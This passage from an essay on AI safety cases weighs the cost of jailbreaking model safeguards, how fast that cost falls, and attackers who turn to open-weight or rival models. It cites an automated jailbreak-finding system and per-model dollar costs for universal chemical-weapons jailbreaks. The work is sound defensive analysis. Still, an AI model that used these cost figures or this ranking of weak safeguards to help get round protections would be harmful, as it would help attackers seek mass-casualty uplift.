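An attack that costs too much for most people this year may not next year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a price halves in a little over three months. If the whole cost of an attack fell at the same rate, the time it would take to go from c to some lower amount b would be

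$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln(c/b)}{\ln 13}$$

An attack that costs $300,000 today would come within the novice's $30,000 budget in about 11 months.

This is a pessimistic calculation for most attacks, because only some of their costs fall with the price of AI. For example, an attack might take $10,000 of an expert's time and $1,000 of calls to language models. If only the model calls get 13 times cheaper, the attack still costs $10,077 a year later. The provider also decides what to charge for the model under attack, and may improve its safeguards in the meantime.

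However, automation can make labour one of the attacker costs that are falling. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks in the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons. The goal was for the system to match or exceed all of Anthropic's bug-bounty participants combined, and Anthropic marked it as completed on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. If criminals could run a similar system without getting banned, the $10,000 of expert time in the example would start to get cheaper too.

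Any attacker cost in a safety case, including one measured in red-team hours, should come with the date of the estimate, a list of the tools the testers used, and a deadline for the developer to measure it again. A year between measurements seems much too long when model calls make up most of the estimated cost.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

A defence prevents less harm than the ranking suggests if the attackers it stops can use something else. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. So if a closed model gains a new hacking ability today, attackers may be able to download a model with a comparable ability and no safeguards in about half a year. Defenders can still benefit from that delay by using the closed model to find and fix flaws first. The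 gap in biology could be different.

Anthropic built this idea into a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now get the lowest rating, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

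The company applies similar reasoning to its filters for Claude Fable 5. The filters are meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while allowing more of the searches that those models can already do.

In the ranking, substitutes reduce the drop in attackers' success that a defence causes. Suppose 80% of the mass-casualty attackers whom the defence would have stopped could succeed just as well with an open model. The drop then shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, and the priority falls from 5 to 1, below that of injection. If the open model is worse at the task, the drop should shrink by less.

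Attackers can also switch to another company's closed model. By FAR.AI's estimates, fixing Grok 4.5 alone would raise the cost of the cheapest universal jailbreak for chemical weapons among the tested models only from $102 to $307, the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fixing both would raise it above $14,200. Additional security spending would therefore probably do more good at the companies with the weakest safeguards, but the companies with the strongest safeguards can't spend their money on fixing other companies' models.

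Companies can also use this reasoning as an excuse. If three companies offer equally capable and equally unprotected models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make little difference. The uplift model has the same weakness if the "no assistant" baseline includes rivals' models. In the earlier example, the protected assistant added $7.5 million of expected harm a year to a baseline of $7.5 million. If a rival's assistant had already raised the baseline to $15 million, a second assistant with the same protection might seem to add nothing.

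In its scaling policy, Anthropic tries to limit this by distinguishing the risk its own models add from the total risk across the industry. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models pose similar risks. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the executives, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the risk report. The availability of substitutes could reasonably affect which defences a developer funds first, but it is a poor reason to fund no defences at all.

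### What research results can support

Researchers seldom design their experiments for safety cases, so a developer has to be careful about which premise a result supports.

| Result | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| A white-box attack works | The model has a weakness that needs explaining | An estimate of how many outsiders will exploit it |
| An attack has a measured price | Someone with the same tools and access could do it for about this much on that date | A minimum cost for every attacker |
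| A search finds no jailbreak | That method of searching is expensive or doesn't work | A claim that no other method is cheaper |
| Red-teamers need many hours | An estimate of the delay for people with similar skill and access | An estimate of how many people will try |
| A model helps people in a trial | The unprotected model is useful for the tested task | The chance of completing a real attack |
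| Investigators record incidents | Attackers use the method, at least this often | The frequency of rare catastrophes |

A successful attack is useful even if its assumptions are unrealistic. A white-box attack on a closed model, for example, can reveal a weakness, and the developer can then check whether an outsider could exploit it through the product. If the attack needs gradients and doesn't carry over to the commercial service, the developer can fix the weakness after others that are easier to exploit.

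Worst-case tests are still worth running regularly. When a defence holds up against an attacker with full knowledge, ample computing power and no fear of bans, the developer doesn't have to forecast how quickly attacks will get cheaper. If a defence works only because attacks cost $300,000, the developer has to re-examine it whenever prices fall. The developer also already has the weights, so a white-box test costs it far less than it would cost an outsider, and the test may reveal weaknesses that black-box testers would take months to find.

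Worst-case tests matter most for harms that must not happen even once. A company can learn from its first hundred prompt injections and adjust its spending, but it may not get a useful warning before mass-casualty misuse. For ordinary fraud, paying to stop a theoretical attack that no criminal would bother with is usually a waste. If the same attack applies to a filter that protects against biological weapons, the company should either fix the weakness or document why it is leaving it and set a date to check whether that reason still holds.
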